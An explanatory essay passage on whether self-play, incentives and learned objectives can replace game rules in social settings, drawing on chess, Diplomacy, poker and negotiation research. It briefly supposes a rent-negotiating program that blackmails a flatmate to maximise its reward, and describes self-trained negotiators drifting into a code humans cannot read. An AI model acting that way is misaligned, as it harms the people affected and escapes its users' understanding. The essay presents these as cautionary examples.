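# Learning in Social Domains Without Explicit Rules: Self-Play, Incentives and Learned Objectives

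## What does a game supply that a social situation lacks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. In each situation, the agent picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. In self-play, the other players in training are current or past copies of the agent.

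*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and several video games among the domains where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise. Negotiating a contract, working in a team, persuading a voter and setting a tax also involve several parties who react to one another, but they have no rulebook, and much of what made the board games learnable came from the rulebook. Researchers have three main candidates for replacing it: practice against copies of oneself, incentives that someone designs or a program learns, and objectives that a program learns from human judgement. Whether any of them can replace it depends on what the rules contributed to learning.

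### What a rulebook fixes

The standard mathematical description of several agents learning together is the Markov game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a tuple (S, A, R, P, μ), and someone has to supply every entry before training can start:

- S is the set of states, meaning every situation the game can be in.
- A gives, for each player j and each state s, the set Aʲ(s) of actions open to that player there.
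- R contains one reward function rʲ per player, which turns a state and everybody's actions into a number for player j.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the game moves to state s′ when the players take the joint action a in state s.
- μ is the probability distribution over starting states.

Player j tries to maximize its expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ rʲ(sₜ, aₜ)], where t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Since rʲ is a function of everyone's actions, how good a player's move is depends on what the others do. Zhang and colleagues add an entry for what each player observes, because a poker player sees her own cards but not the whole state.

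A complete description of a game can be short. *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (Thielscher, 2010) extends a formal language for writing game rules, so that a program can play an unfamiliar game from the description alone. An author uses the extended language's ten keywords to specify the players, the starting position, what each player perceives, which moves are legal, what follows from them, when play ends, and how many points each player gets. One example is a complete card game in about thirty lines. A dealer gives Jane and Rick one card each from a pack of eight, each of them goes all-in or folds, and the game ends. If both go all-in, the player with the higher card gets 100 points and the other gets none. If only one goes all-in, that player gets 75 points and the other gets 25. If both fold, each gets 50.

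In this language, two lines specify that the players in ordinary chess see each other's moves. Deleting just those lines turns the game into Kriegspiel, a variant in which players don't see their opponent's moves and need an arbiter to tell them when a move is impossible.

Once a game's rules are written down, a large language model can do much of the work of turning them into software. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a model the text of a game's rules and the records of a few randomly played games. The model wrote functions for the legal moves, the transitions, the observations, the rewards and the end of play. Automatic tests compared the code's predictions with the recorded games, and the model repaired the code until every test passed or the budget ran out. An ordinary search program then used the code to look ahead and choose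 moves. The method was tested on ten games, four of them invented for the purpose, and in nine it did as well as or better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The tests work because the real game has one right answer about what happened after each move. For games with hidden cards, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires another function that takes what a player has seen so far and produces a full history of the game consistent with it.

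Software also provides unlimited restarts and immediate results, which a printed rulebook does not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how easily software can supply them. Its developers wanted an engine that could run at 1,000 frames per second, and they let random programs take up to a million steps in a game just to check that nobody could win the later levels by luck. According to *Sensi* (2026), one of the actions in these games is a reset, and every action returns a status code whose possible values include "win" and "game over".

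### Chess and the rent

Suppose three flatmates have found a flat for 2,400 euros a month. The rooms differ in size, one flatmate earns twice what the others do, and they have to agree on who pays what. The table compares their problem with chess. The chess entries come from the Laws of Chess approved by FIDE (2022), the game's international federation.

| What the rules fix | Chess | Splitting the rent | State of the entry for the rent |
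|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays | Two opponents | Three people on the lease, and perhaps the partner who sleeps there four nights a week | Disputed |
| Starting position | 32 pieces on set squares | Last year's split, or equal shares, or whoever has already moved into the big room | Disputed |
| What each sees | The whole board and every move | One's own budget and other options; those of the others only as far as they reveal them | Mostly missing |
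| Legal moves | A closed list for each piece | Any offer, threat, favour, joke or delay | Missing |
| What follows from a move | Exactly one new position | A counter-offer, a sulk, a search for another flat | Missing |
| When play ends | Checkmate, stalemate, dead position, resignation or agreed draw | When all three say yes, until somebody reopens the matter | Open to change |
| Who won | Win, loss or draw | Nobody has a score; equal shares, shares by floor area and shares by income each have a defender | Disputed |

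Hidden information is manageable when a player knows the possibilities. Jane does not know Rick's card, but she knows it is one of seven, so she can work out her chances. A flatmate who suspects that another has money in reserve, or a second flat lined up, has no such list of possibilities.

It is harder still to record who won. Suppose the tenant of the small room gets his share cut from 800 to 650 and the other two pay 875 each. He has gained 150 a month, but if one of the others resents it and moves out at Christmas, he may have to find another third of the rent. How much he should mind that risk depends on how he weighs money against getting on with his flatmates, and he may not know that until December. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, but here all three do badly if they quarrel for so long that the landlord lets the flat to someone else.

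A game also fixes its procedure in advance. Chess players can't decide in the middle of a game that bishops may jump, and although they can agree to a draw, the Laws already define what that agreement means. The flatmates have to choose a procedure themselves. They could agree to vote, draw lots, or submit sealed bids that set the prices of the rooms, and they would then have a fully specified game that a program could train on. But the high earner will probably like the bidding more than the others do, so much of the quarrel would move to the choice of procedure.

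Researchers write negotiation games with complete rules. In one that Thielscher formalises, a player may offer to swap one of its coloured chips for one of another player's, and only that other player sees the offer. The rules are complete because someone decided beforehand that players can talk only about chips.

### Three meanings of "no explicit rules"

People who say a setting has no explicit rules may mean that the consequences of actions are fixed but unknown to the learner. They may also mean that the payoffs are unstated, so nothing in the setting produces a score, or that the people bound by the rules can renegotiate them. The rent example has all three features. Most of the technical success so far has been with unknown consequences.

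AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, with the rules built in. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) list three ways AlphaZero used those rules while it looked ahead: to compute the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. In its successor, MuZero, a learned model does all of this. One part of the model turns the observed board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which need not resemble a board. A second part takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third part uses each hidden state to predict which move to play and how the game will turn out.

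In training, the model follows a recorded game for five moves ahead, and its parameters θ change so as to reduce the error

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²,

in which k counts the imagined steps and the last term keeps the parameters small. The predicted reward r should match the reward u that in fact arrived, the predicted value v should match the result z, and the predicted move probabilities p should match those that a full search recommended, π. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games it beat the previous best program in 42.

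The important quantity here is the observed reward, u. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the reward targets "are simply the observed rewards", which were +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A game program containing the rules determined who had won, listed the legal moves in the actual position at each turn, and started a new game whenever training required one. For the board games, the training memory held the most recent million games. The method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. In *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) hoped that its ideas would help in robotics, industrial systems and other messy settings where the rules are unknown. That seems reasonable for a factory, where machines respond in a stable way and an engineer can measure output, but nothing in the flat produces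 a reward u.

*ARC-AGI-3* goes further than MuZero by withholding the objective too, so the player has to find out both what the actions do and what counts as winning. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some idea of how much this hurts performance. In one text-based game, Gemini cleared seven of eight levels with the rules and two without them, though this is only a single game. Withholding the rules does not always prevent success. *DiG-bench* also includes five text games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as text allows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without the rules.

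Each of these games still has a fixed winning condition, written by its author. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) points out that the released games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, and a program can map a game systematically. The flatmates may respond differently to an offer of 700 euros on Tuesday than they did on Monday, partly because they remember Monday. Including everything that anyone remembers in the state would restore the Markov property, but then nobody could write down the state.

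When payoffs are unstated, more exploration does not help, because there is nothing to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar limit on today's reasoning models. By its account, they can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain returns an exact measure of correctness, which the rent example lacks.

Another difficulty is that people can renegotiate the rules of a social situation. A larger Markov game can represent this by including the current rules in the state and making "propose a new rule" an action. But someone would have to list in advance every rule that anyone might propose and what would follow from adopting it, and social situations lack such a list.

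### Why nobody can simply write the rules down

Economists and lawyers know the problem from contracts. A complete contract would state what each party owes the other in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, describing the ones they do foresee may cost more than it is worth, and no court can measure some of what the parties care about, such as effort or good faith. Where the text lacks a term, the parties rely on courts, the customs of their trade and a shared sense of what a reasonable person would have meant to supply one.

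A reward function is a contract of this sort between a designer and an agent, and it covers only what the designer thought of and could measure. Suppose the tenant of the small room has a program negotiate for him and rewards it with one point for every euro below 800. The program might get him down to 600 by threatening to tell the landlord about the partner who sleeps there. A friend given the same instruction would not do that, even if nobody had forbidden it. A program built on a language model was trained on a great deal of text about how friends behave, but its reward contains no term for behaving like one. The tenant can add a penalty for blackmail, but he will then need one for lying about a rival offer and one for wearing the others down with forty messages a night. He will think of most of these penalties only after the program has done what they are meant to prevent.

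Even the rules of chess are incomplete. FIDE acknowledges in the preface to its Laws that they "cannot cover all possible situations" and asks arbiters to reason from analogous cases. Those cases concern knocked-over pieces, faulty clocks and late arrivals. A software version of chess removes nearly all of these gaps because it leaves out the physical setting. In the rent problem, the gaps concern who has a say and what would count as a good result, so a version without those questions would no longer be the flatmates' problem.

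Each of the three candidate substitutes is meant to supply a different part of what a social situation lacks. Self-play is meant to supply the other participants and the ability to start over. Copies of the agent play the flatmates, and over many repeated negotiations the agent learns what tends to follow from an offer, to the extent that copies react as people do. Incentives are meant to link actions dependably to outcomes. A deposit that a tenant forfeits by leaving early, or a bidding scheme for the rooms, gives everyone a payoff they can compute and a reason to keep to the agreement. Learned objectives are meant to supply the missing score. People compare pairs of finished negotiations and say which went better, and a reward model trained on their answers produces the score that the rules provide in chess.

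## Why does self-play work in two-player contests, and where does the guarantee end?

Copies of an agent can stand in for other participants only if what the agent learns from them still works when it plays someone else. There is a proof that it does in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Examples are chess, Go and two-player poker.

### A policy that works against anyone

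Matching pennies is among the smallest games of this kind. Anna and Ben each show a coin. If the coins match, Ben pays Anna a euro, and if they differ, she pays him a euro. If Anna always shows heads, Ben can win every round by showing tails. But if she shows heads half the time, at random, she breaks even on average whatever Ben does, even if he knows her policy.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a policy like this for each side. Write u(p, r) for the first player's average payoff when she uses policy p and her opponent replies with policy r, where both may randomise. The minimax theorem states that

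maxₚ minᵣ u(p, r) = minᵣ maxₚ u(p, r) = v.

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and her opponent picks the reply that hurts her most. On the right, the opponent commits first. Since the two sides are equal, a player who randomises well loses nothing when her policy becomes known. The number v is the value of the game, and it is zero in a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage. Chess may favour White, but a match in which each player has White once is balanced.

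Self-play looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose p* and r* form one. Ben can't gain by switching from r* to some other policy r, and because his gains are Anna's losses, his switch can't leave her worse off:

u(p*, r) ≥ u(p*, r*) = v, for every r.

"Every r" includes policies that nobody has thought of yet, so an agent that has learned p* needs no knowledge of its opponent. Strategies from equilibria found in separate training runs can also be combined. If another run finds the equilibrium pair p′ and r′, then playing p* against r′ still gives Anna exactly v, because p* guarantees her at least v and r′ limits her to at most v.

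This guarantee only protects a player from losing on average. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even in the long run. In poker, an equilibrium policy also wins money, because opponents make mistakes against it. Noam Brown, who built poker programs that beat top professionals, explains in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from June 2025, how a human expert can earn more than this policy. Against somebody who folds too easily, the expert bluffs constantly, but a player who does this can be tricked in turn. The poker programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000 hands to work out an opponent's weaknesses, while a good human needs about a dozen. Their developers settled for a policy that would not lose on average, which they obtained through self-play.

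### How practice finds it

One of the simplest learning rules with a proof behind it is Hedge. After each round, a player raises the probability of actions that would have done well against the opponent's current policy and lowers the others:

pₜ₊₁(a) = pₜ(a) · exp(η uₜ(a)) / Zₜ.

Here uₜ(a) is the average payoff of action a in round t, η is the step size, and Zₜ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

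Let η be 0.5, and suppose Anna starts by showing heads with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.5. Ben's average payoff is then −0.6 for heads and +0.6 for tails, so he multiplies the probability of heads by e^(−0.3), about 0.74, and that of tails by e^(0.3), about 1.35. After rescaling, he shows heads with probability 0.35. Anna stays at 0.8 because heads and tails both had an average payoff of zero for her while Ben was at 0.5. In the next round, Ben favours tails, which makes tails the better choice for Anna, so she begins to shift towards it.

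| Round | Anna's chance of heads | Ben's chance of heads | Anna's average so far | Ben's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

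The current policies never settle. Anna shifts toward the side Ben is more likely to show, Ben shifts away from the side Anna is more likely to show, and the swings get wider. By round 32 Anna almost never shows heads, so an opponent could easily exploit her at that point. The players' average policies, however, approach one half. In each round, the logarithm of Anna's odds of showing heads changes by 4η times Ben's chance of heads minus one half. After T rounds, the total change is therefore 4ηT times Ben's *average* chance of heads minus one half. Anna's log-odds grow only about as fast as the square root of T, so Ben's average must approach one half. The same argument applies to Anna's average with the roles reversed. After 1,000 rounds both averages are within about 0.02 of one half, and after 10,000 they are within 0.01.

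The general result uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. The Hedge algorithm, with suitably small steps, drives average regret towards zero against any opponent. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game have average regret of at most ε, their average policies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. Neither player needs human games or prior knowledge of strategy.

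### Which side of the road

In some games, the players' interests don't conflict. For example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each picks left or right. Both score 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise.

Two copies of a driver learn this game with Hedge, using η = 1 and starting with a 0.55 probability of choosing left. The expected score is 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right, so the probability of choosing left rises to 0.57, then to 0.61, and reaches 0.99 by the tenth round. The pair's expected score is then nearly 1 per round. If the initial probability is 0.45 instead, both copies learn to choose right and score just as well.

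Suppose that over many runs the initial tilt favors each side equally often. If drivers from separate runs are paired, half of the pairs match and score 1, and the other half crash and score 0, for an average of 0.5. Two untrained drivers who each chose a side by coin toss would also average 0.5.

Two drivers are at a Nash equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who keeps left will collide with one who keeps right. More computing power doesn't help, because longer training only raises the probability that a driver chooses the side it already prefers, say from 0.99 to 0.999, and a bigger network only gets there faster. The driver needs to know which side other drivers use. It could learn this by watching a real road for ten minutes, but not by practicing with a copy of itself.

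The road game also has a policy that is safe against everybody. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0.5. Such caution was the best anyone could do in matching pennies, but it makes no sense here. Brown says in the Latent Space interview that outside two-player zero-sum games, the defensive policy is "actually not a useful policy anymore".

In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) use the same payoffs to show that an equilibrium policy can fail against newcomers, even those playing an equilibrium of their own. They also explain that outside two-player zero-sum games, learners with vanishing regret need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Instead, they end up behaving as if a mediator, such as a traffic light, were telling each player what to do. Copies that train together don't need an actual mediator because their shared history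 can coordinate them.

Suppose two drivers have learned to take turns at a junction, so that whenever one goes, the other waits. Each goes half the time, so each driver's average policy is "go with probability one half". If both follow that policy at a junction where they have no shared history, they both go and crash in a quarter of cases, and both wait in another quarter. Averaging helped Anna and Ben, but it makes these drivers lose their coordination, even though they come from the same run.

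### Offers that people reject

A learner has no reason to prefer one driving convention to the other. In the ultimatum game, standard game theory recommends a single answer, but a learner that finds it still does badly with people.

One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide 100 euros. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts even one euro. A proposer who expects this offers one euro and keeps 99.

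Strictly, this is not the only Nash equilibrium. *Ultimatum game* (2023) works through a version with two possible offers. If the responder's policy is to reject the lower offer, the proposer does best to make the higher one, and the responder loses nothing by the threat because he never carries it out. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because the threat isn't credible, since the responder would lose money by rejecting a low offer. They keep only the "subgame perfect" equilibrium, in which each player's policy remains the best one from every point the game could reach. In self-play for money, the responder likewise learns to accept low offers each time one comes up during training.

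People do carry out the threat. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which responders rejected an offer of 10% about 90% of the time. Proposers most commonly offered 40–50%, which responders typically accepted. *A Reactive-Darwinian Model for the Ultimatum Game* (2019) notes that responders frequently reject offers below a third.

On those figures, a proposer who offers 10 euros out of 100 keeps 90 about one time in ten, for an average of 9 euros. One who offers 45 keeps 55 nearly every time. The policy that is rational against copies of itself therefore earns less than a fifth as much as the 45-euro offer. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) reports that, on detailed analysis, human proposers in the experiments match their offers to the chances of acceptance in order to earn more. They are best-responding to people, while the self-trained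 proposer best-responds to a responder that exists only in training.

Self-play in bargaining can end at offers above the lowest one. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents trained on bargaining over several rounds could offer either a low share or an equal one. They began with low offers and shifted towards equal ones, which the other side was more likely to accept. In one game, which rewarded the players for keeping play going, the trained proposer split 90–10 in 47% of cases and 50–50 in 53%. This mixture is closer to human behaviour than always making the lowest offer, but it came from the game's incentives and the way the two networks happened to learn together. Nothing in the training would have corrected it if people had disliked it.

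Some artificial players do not start from scratch. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) had language models with profiles drawn from survey data play a single round of the game. The models offered 41 out of 100 on average and often rejected low offers. They learned this behavior from human writing, and further training against copies of themselves, with money as the only reward, would do nothing to preserve it.

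### What happened in Diplomacy

Toy games show that self-play can go wrong. Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, provides the clearest test of whether it also goes wrong in a game that people care about. Seven players move armies and fleets on a map of 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres, and whoever controls 18 supply centres wins. All players write down their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold, or support another unit's move, and an attack often succeeds only if a second player's support order matches it exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal only through their moves.

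In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA on this game without any human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, too many for DORA to consider, so a policy network proposes a short list for each player. A value network estimates how good the position after each combination would be. Regret matching, an algorithm related to Hedge, then looks for an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders.

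The short list may lack the one good move, so the program also takes promising orders, changes those of a few neighbouring units, and adds a variation if it beats the current equilibrium. After each turn, training nudges the estimated value V of position s towards what the equilibrium would bring:

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r(s) + γ Σₐ σ(a) V(f(s, a)) ].

The sum runs over joint actions a, σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of a, f(s, a) is the resulting position, and α is the learning rate. r and γ are defined as in the Markov game. The program computes f exactly from the rules.

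Bakhtin and colleagues first tried DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. They invited top players of the variant to practise against the program as long as they liked, then play 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side to play. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. So the enormous number of moves does not by itself make self-play fail, at least in this game.

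Even here, DORA only approximated an equilibrium. When the researchers froze the program and trained another one solely to beat it, the new program won about 90% of their games. The minimax guarantee covers only an exact equilibrium policy, and a program can beat the best humans while still being far from one.

The results differ with seven players. The researchers seated one copy of an agent with six copies of another, so an agent as good as the others would score one seventh, or 14.3%. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs built on records of human games. The "human-started" agent began as a network trained on human games and then improved through a version of DORA's self-play.

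| Agent A | Agent B | One A among six Bs | One B among six As |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% | 2.2% |

DORA is clearly a competent player, since six copies of it easily beat any lone outsider. But one DORA among six SearchBots scores somewhat less than an equal share, and one DORA among six DipNets scores less than half of the 49.4% that SearchBot gets against the same opponents.

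The third row of the table makes it unlikely that DORA simply learned to play less well than SearchBot. The second DORA differs from the first only in its random seed, the number that starts off the chance elements of training, yet each fails badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs reached different equilibria. Two players who would both gain by attacking a third have to agree on where to attack, or on which of them attacks and which supports. As in the road game, each answer can be stable. Six copies that share the same answers will support one another's attacks and defeat the seventh player, which learned different ones.

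The human-started agent's results support the same conclusion. Self-play made it much stronger among SearchBots, but its starting point seems to have determined which set of conventions it improved. The main limit of the evidence is that no person played in these seven-player tests, so the claim about human play rests on programs that learned from human games.

Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, since the players divide a single victory between them, but the guarantee fails because there are more than two players. Similarly, the three flatmates' shares of the rent always add up to 2,400 euros, so the others must pay each euro that one of them saves, but two of them can still gain by siding against the third.

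### Why poker with six players works anyway

The guarantee no longer holds once a third player joins. Yet programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em, although no theorem guaranteed that they would play well. MacQueen and Wright investigated what such a game has that other multiplayer games lack.

Their answer starts from games that break up into pairs. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, one with each of the others:

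uᵢ(s) = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the policy of player i. Suppose each of these small games is constant-sum, which is zero-sum except that the two payoffs may add up to some other fixed number. Then opponents gain nothing by coordinating against a player, because the harm that each of them does is simply added to the rest.

That still isn't quite enough, as a three-player example from the paper shows. Carla can relax or defend herself, while Dan and Eva can each attack Carla or attack the other. If Carla relaxes while Dan and Eva attack each other, the three are in equilibrium, because nobody gains by deviating alone. If Dan turns on Carla, for example, he wins an amount β from her but loses β to Eva, whose attack he no longer cancels. But if Dan and Eva both turn on Carla, she loses 2β. Relaxing is safe for her only while her opponents attack each other, and new opponents may not do so.

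MacQueen and Wright therefore add a condition called subgame stability. Taking each pair's small game alone, neither player should be able to gain more than a small amount γ by deviating. Few real games split perfectly, so another number, δ, measures how far a game's payoffs lie from those of the nearest game that does. For n players, they prove that a policy learned through self-play has

vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ,

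where vulnerability is the most that a player can lose, compared with the training result, when new opponents do their worst. If γ and δ are both zero, the policy is as safe as in a two-player contest, however many sit at the table.

Texas hold 'em is too large to measure γ and δ in, so the measurements come from a three-player version of Leduc poker, a miniature game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. Over 30 runs, policies learned by self-play lay in a part of the game where δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which puts the bound at about 0.026 in the game's units of payoff. On average, the bounds were two and a half times the policies' actual vulnerability. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players need a shared code for hints, γ and δ were both much higher, and policies from separate runs played badly together.

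The phrase "part of the game" matters because a game may split into pairs only once mistakes are left out. MacQueen and Wright describe a small card game that doesn't split into pairs as a whole, because the player with the bad card can win the pot only if *both* of the others fold. But players with good cards have no reason to fold, and once the analysis leaves out that mistake, the rest of the game splits perfectly. The researchers conjecture that six-player poker may be safe for the same reason, because competent players stay in a part of the game that behaves like a set of two-player contests. Their measurements in Leduc poker involved opponents who had also learned by self-play, so they provide little evidence about play against beginners.

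Most negotiations fall outside this class. The flatmates' agreement takes effect only when all three say yes, so what each of them gets isn't a sum of separate dealings with the other two.

### Brown's warning about Go and chess

Brown, who worked on both DORA and poker, says in the Latent Space interview that he first approached Diplomacy as he had approached poker, by computing an equilibrium and playing it, but this didn't work. If everybody at a table is speaking French, he says, you don't keep talking in English, however good your English is. Likewise, the program has to model the other players and adapt to them.

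He applies the same lesson to language models. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned from human games, then gained strength by searching ahead during play, and finally improved by playing itself. Language models have gone through something like the first two stages, with internet text in place of human games and long reasoning in place of search. Self-play looks like the next step, and Brown says many people see it as perhaps the last one needed for superintelligence. He says "this is where the AlphaGo analogy breaks down," but then softens the claim to say that the step will not be as easy as it was in Go.

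His example is mathematics. One model sets problems, another tries to solve them, and the setter is rewarded whenever the solver fails. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play has a clear target. But the setter can win by asking for products of 30-digit numbers, which are hard for the solver and teach neither model any mathematics. The designers made the game zero-sum by giving up the objective they cared about.

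*Lecture 06* (2025), notes on a lecture Brown gave that October, records the takeaway that people's intuition about self-play is "basically overfit" to two-player zero-sum games like Go and chess, meaning it fits those cases too closely to be a guide to others. The wording may be the note-taker's, but the point matches what Brown says in the interview.

A large number of possible actions is a more practical obstacle that sometimes gets confused with this one. In a conversation published as The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown recalls that researchers hoped to repeat AlphaZero's success without human data in the video game StarCraft, and that it "didn't work out very well". He blames the number of possible actions, and thinks that a big enough network with enough training could in principle do without human data there. DORA's two-player result supports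 his view, since better exploration overcame a similar action space. But more computing power would not resolve the conflict between two drivers who have learned to drive on opposite sides of the road.

According to the lecture notes, Brown suggests that we may really want a "population best response", a policy that does as well as possible against the players it will actually meet. A driver following such a policy would keep to the local side of the road, and a proposer would offer somewhere near half. Computing it takes information about the population, which copies of the agent can't provide. Diplodocus, a later Diplomacy program that Brown also worked on, gets some of that information from records of human games and penalises self-play for straying too far from them.

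## Can agents trained only with each other work with people?

DORA did badly among unfamiliar Diplomacy players, but those players were other programs. Several research groups have paired self-trained agents with people, first in a haggling game and later in cooperative games where both players share one score.

### Haggling over hats

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained neural networks to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging messages in English. Each side had private values for the items, totaling 10 points. If both sides then entered the same deal, each scored the value of what it received. If they entered different deals or reached none, both scored zero.

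The network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, so the researchers trained it further by reinforcement learning. The network negotiated with a copy of itself, and after each conversation the word it had written at position t received a credit of

γ^(T−t) (r − μ),

where r is the score from the deal, μ is the average score so far and T is the length of the conversation. With γ at 0.95, later words counted for more, and training raised the probability of words with positive credit.

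Words affect this credit only through the deal, so good English gets no credit of its own. Suppose one copy happens to write "hat hat hat" and the other responds by taking all the books. If the deal suits both, training reinforces both the odd message and the odd response. After many such accidents, the copies can end up with a code that only they understand. Lewis and colleagues found that letting both copies learn "led to divergence from human language".

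To fix this, they froze the partner at the imitation stage, so the learner could score only with messages that a network trained on human chat responded to well. They also trained the learner to imitate the human dialogues for one update after every four reinforcement learning updates. The resulting programs could converse with people, few of whom seemed to notice that they were talking to a machine.

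The table shows how the programs scored against the frozen imitator and against people, counting failed negotiations as zero. A program with look-ahead drafts ten messages, simulates five continuations of each, and sends the one with the best average result.

| Program | Score against the imitator | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
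| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning helped the program a lot against the imitator, but against people the program did slightly worse than with imitation alone. It often just reworded the same demand, and people walked away with nothing rather than give in, much like responders in the ultimatum game. The imitator, by contrast, reached a deal with the strongest program 94.4% of the time, so practising with it did little to discourage stubbornness.

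Lewis and colleagues point out that the strongest program scored more than the people it faced, 4.6 against 4.2. But the program that only imitated people scored 4.7 and its human partners 5.8, so both sides did better when the program hadn't practised. The remedy preserved the language, but it could not teach the program when a person would walk out.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that purely cooperative games are harder for self-trained agents than competitive ones, even though nobody in a cooperative game has a reason to walk out. They illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the program picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the program picks the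 branch where good play by both would bring 8 points, but the person makes a mistake and the team gets 1.

They tested the idea on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The game was played in five kitchens that pose different problems. In one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In another, neither can make a soup alone, so they have to pass things over a counter.

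For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and used separate halves of the data to train two models to imitate the players. One model was a practice partner for a "human-aware" agent, which began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the model. The other stood in for a person in tests. They also trained some agents by self-play alone and others in a population of three that practised together.

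Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. Their scores fell so far with the stand-in person that the agents struggled to match a program that only imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better, though not as well as an agent that had practised with the stand-in.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after the researchers removed games in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). So the evidence from people is much weaker than the evidence from simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play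 agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitator could not do.

Some of those habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for soup there while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it walked in only one direction for a given part of the job and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

The human-aware agent may have succeeded because it learned something about people, or only because it practised in a wider range of situations, since the imitator behaved more erratically than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but suggested checking it by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which other researchers did six years later.

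### Pulling the odd lever

Recording people takes time and money, so researchers also looked for ways to train a flexible partner without human data. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) wanted a method that designers could use separately to train agents that work together "zero-shot", meaning without having practised with each other.

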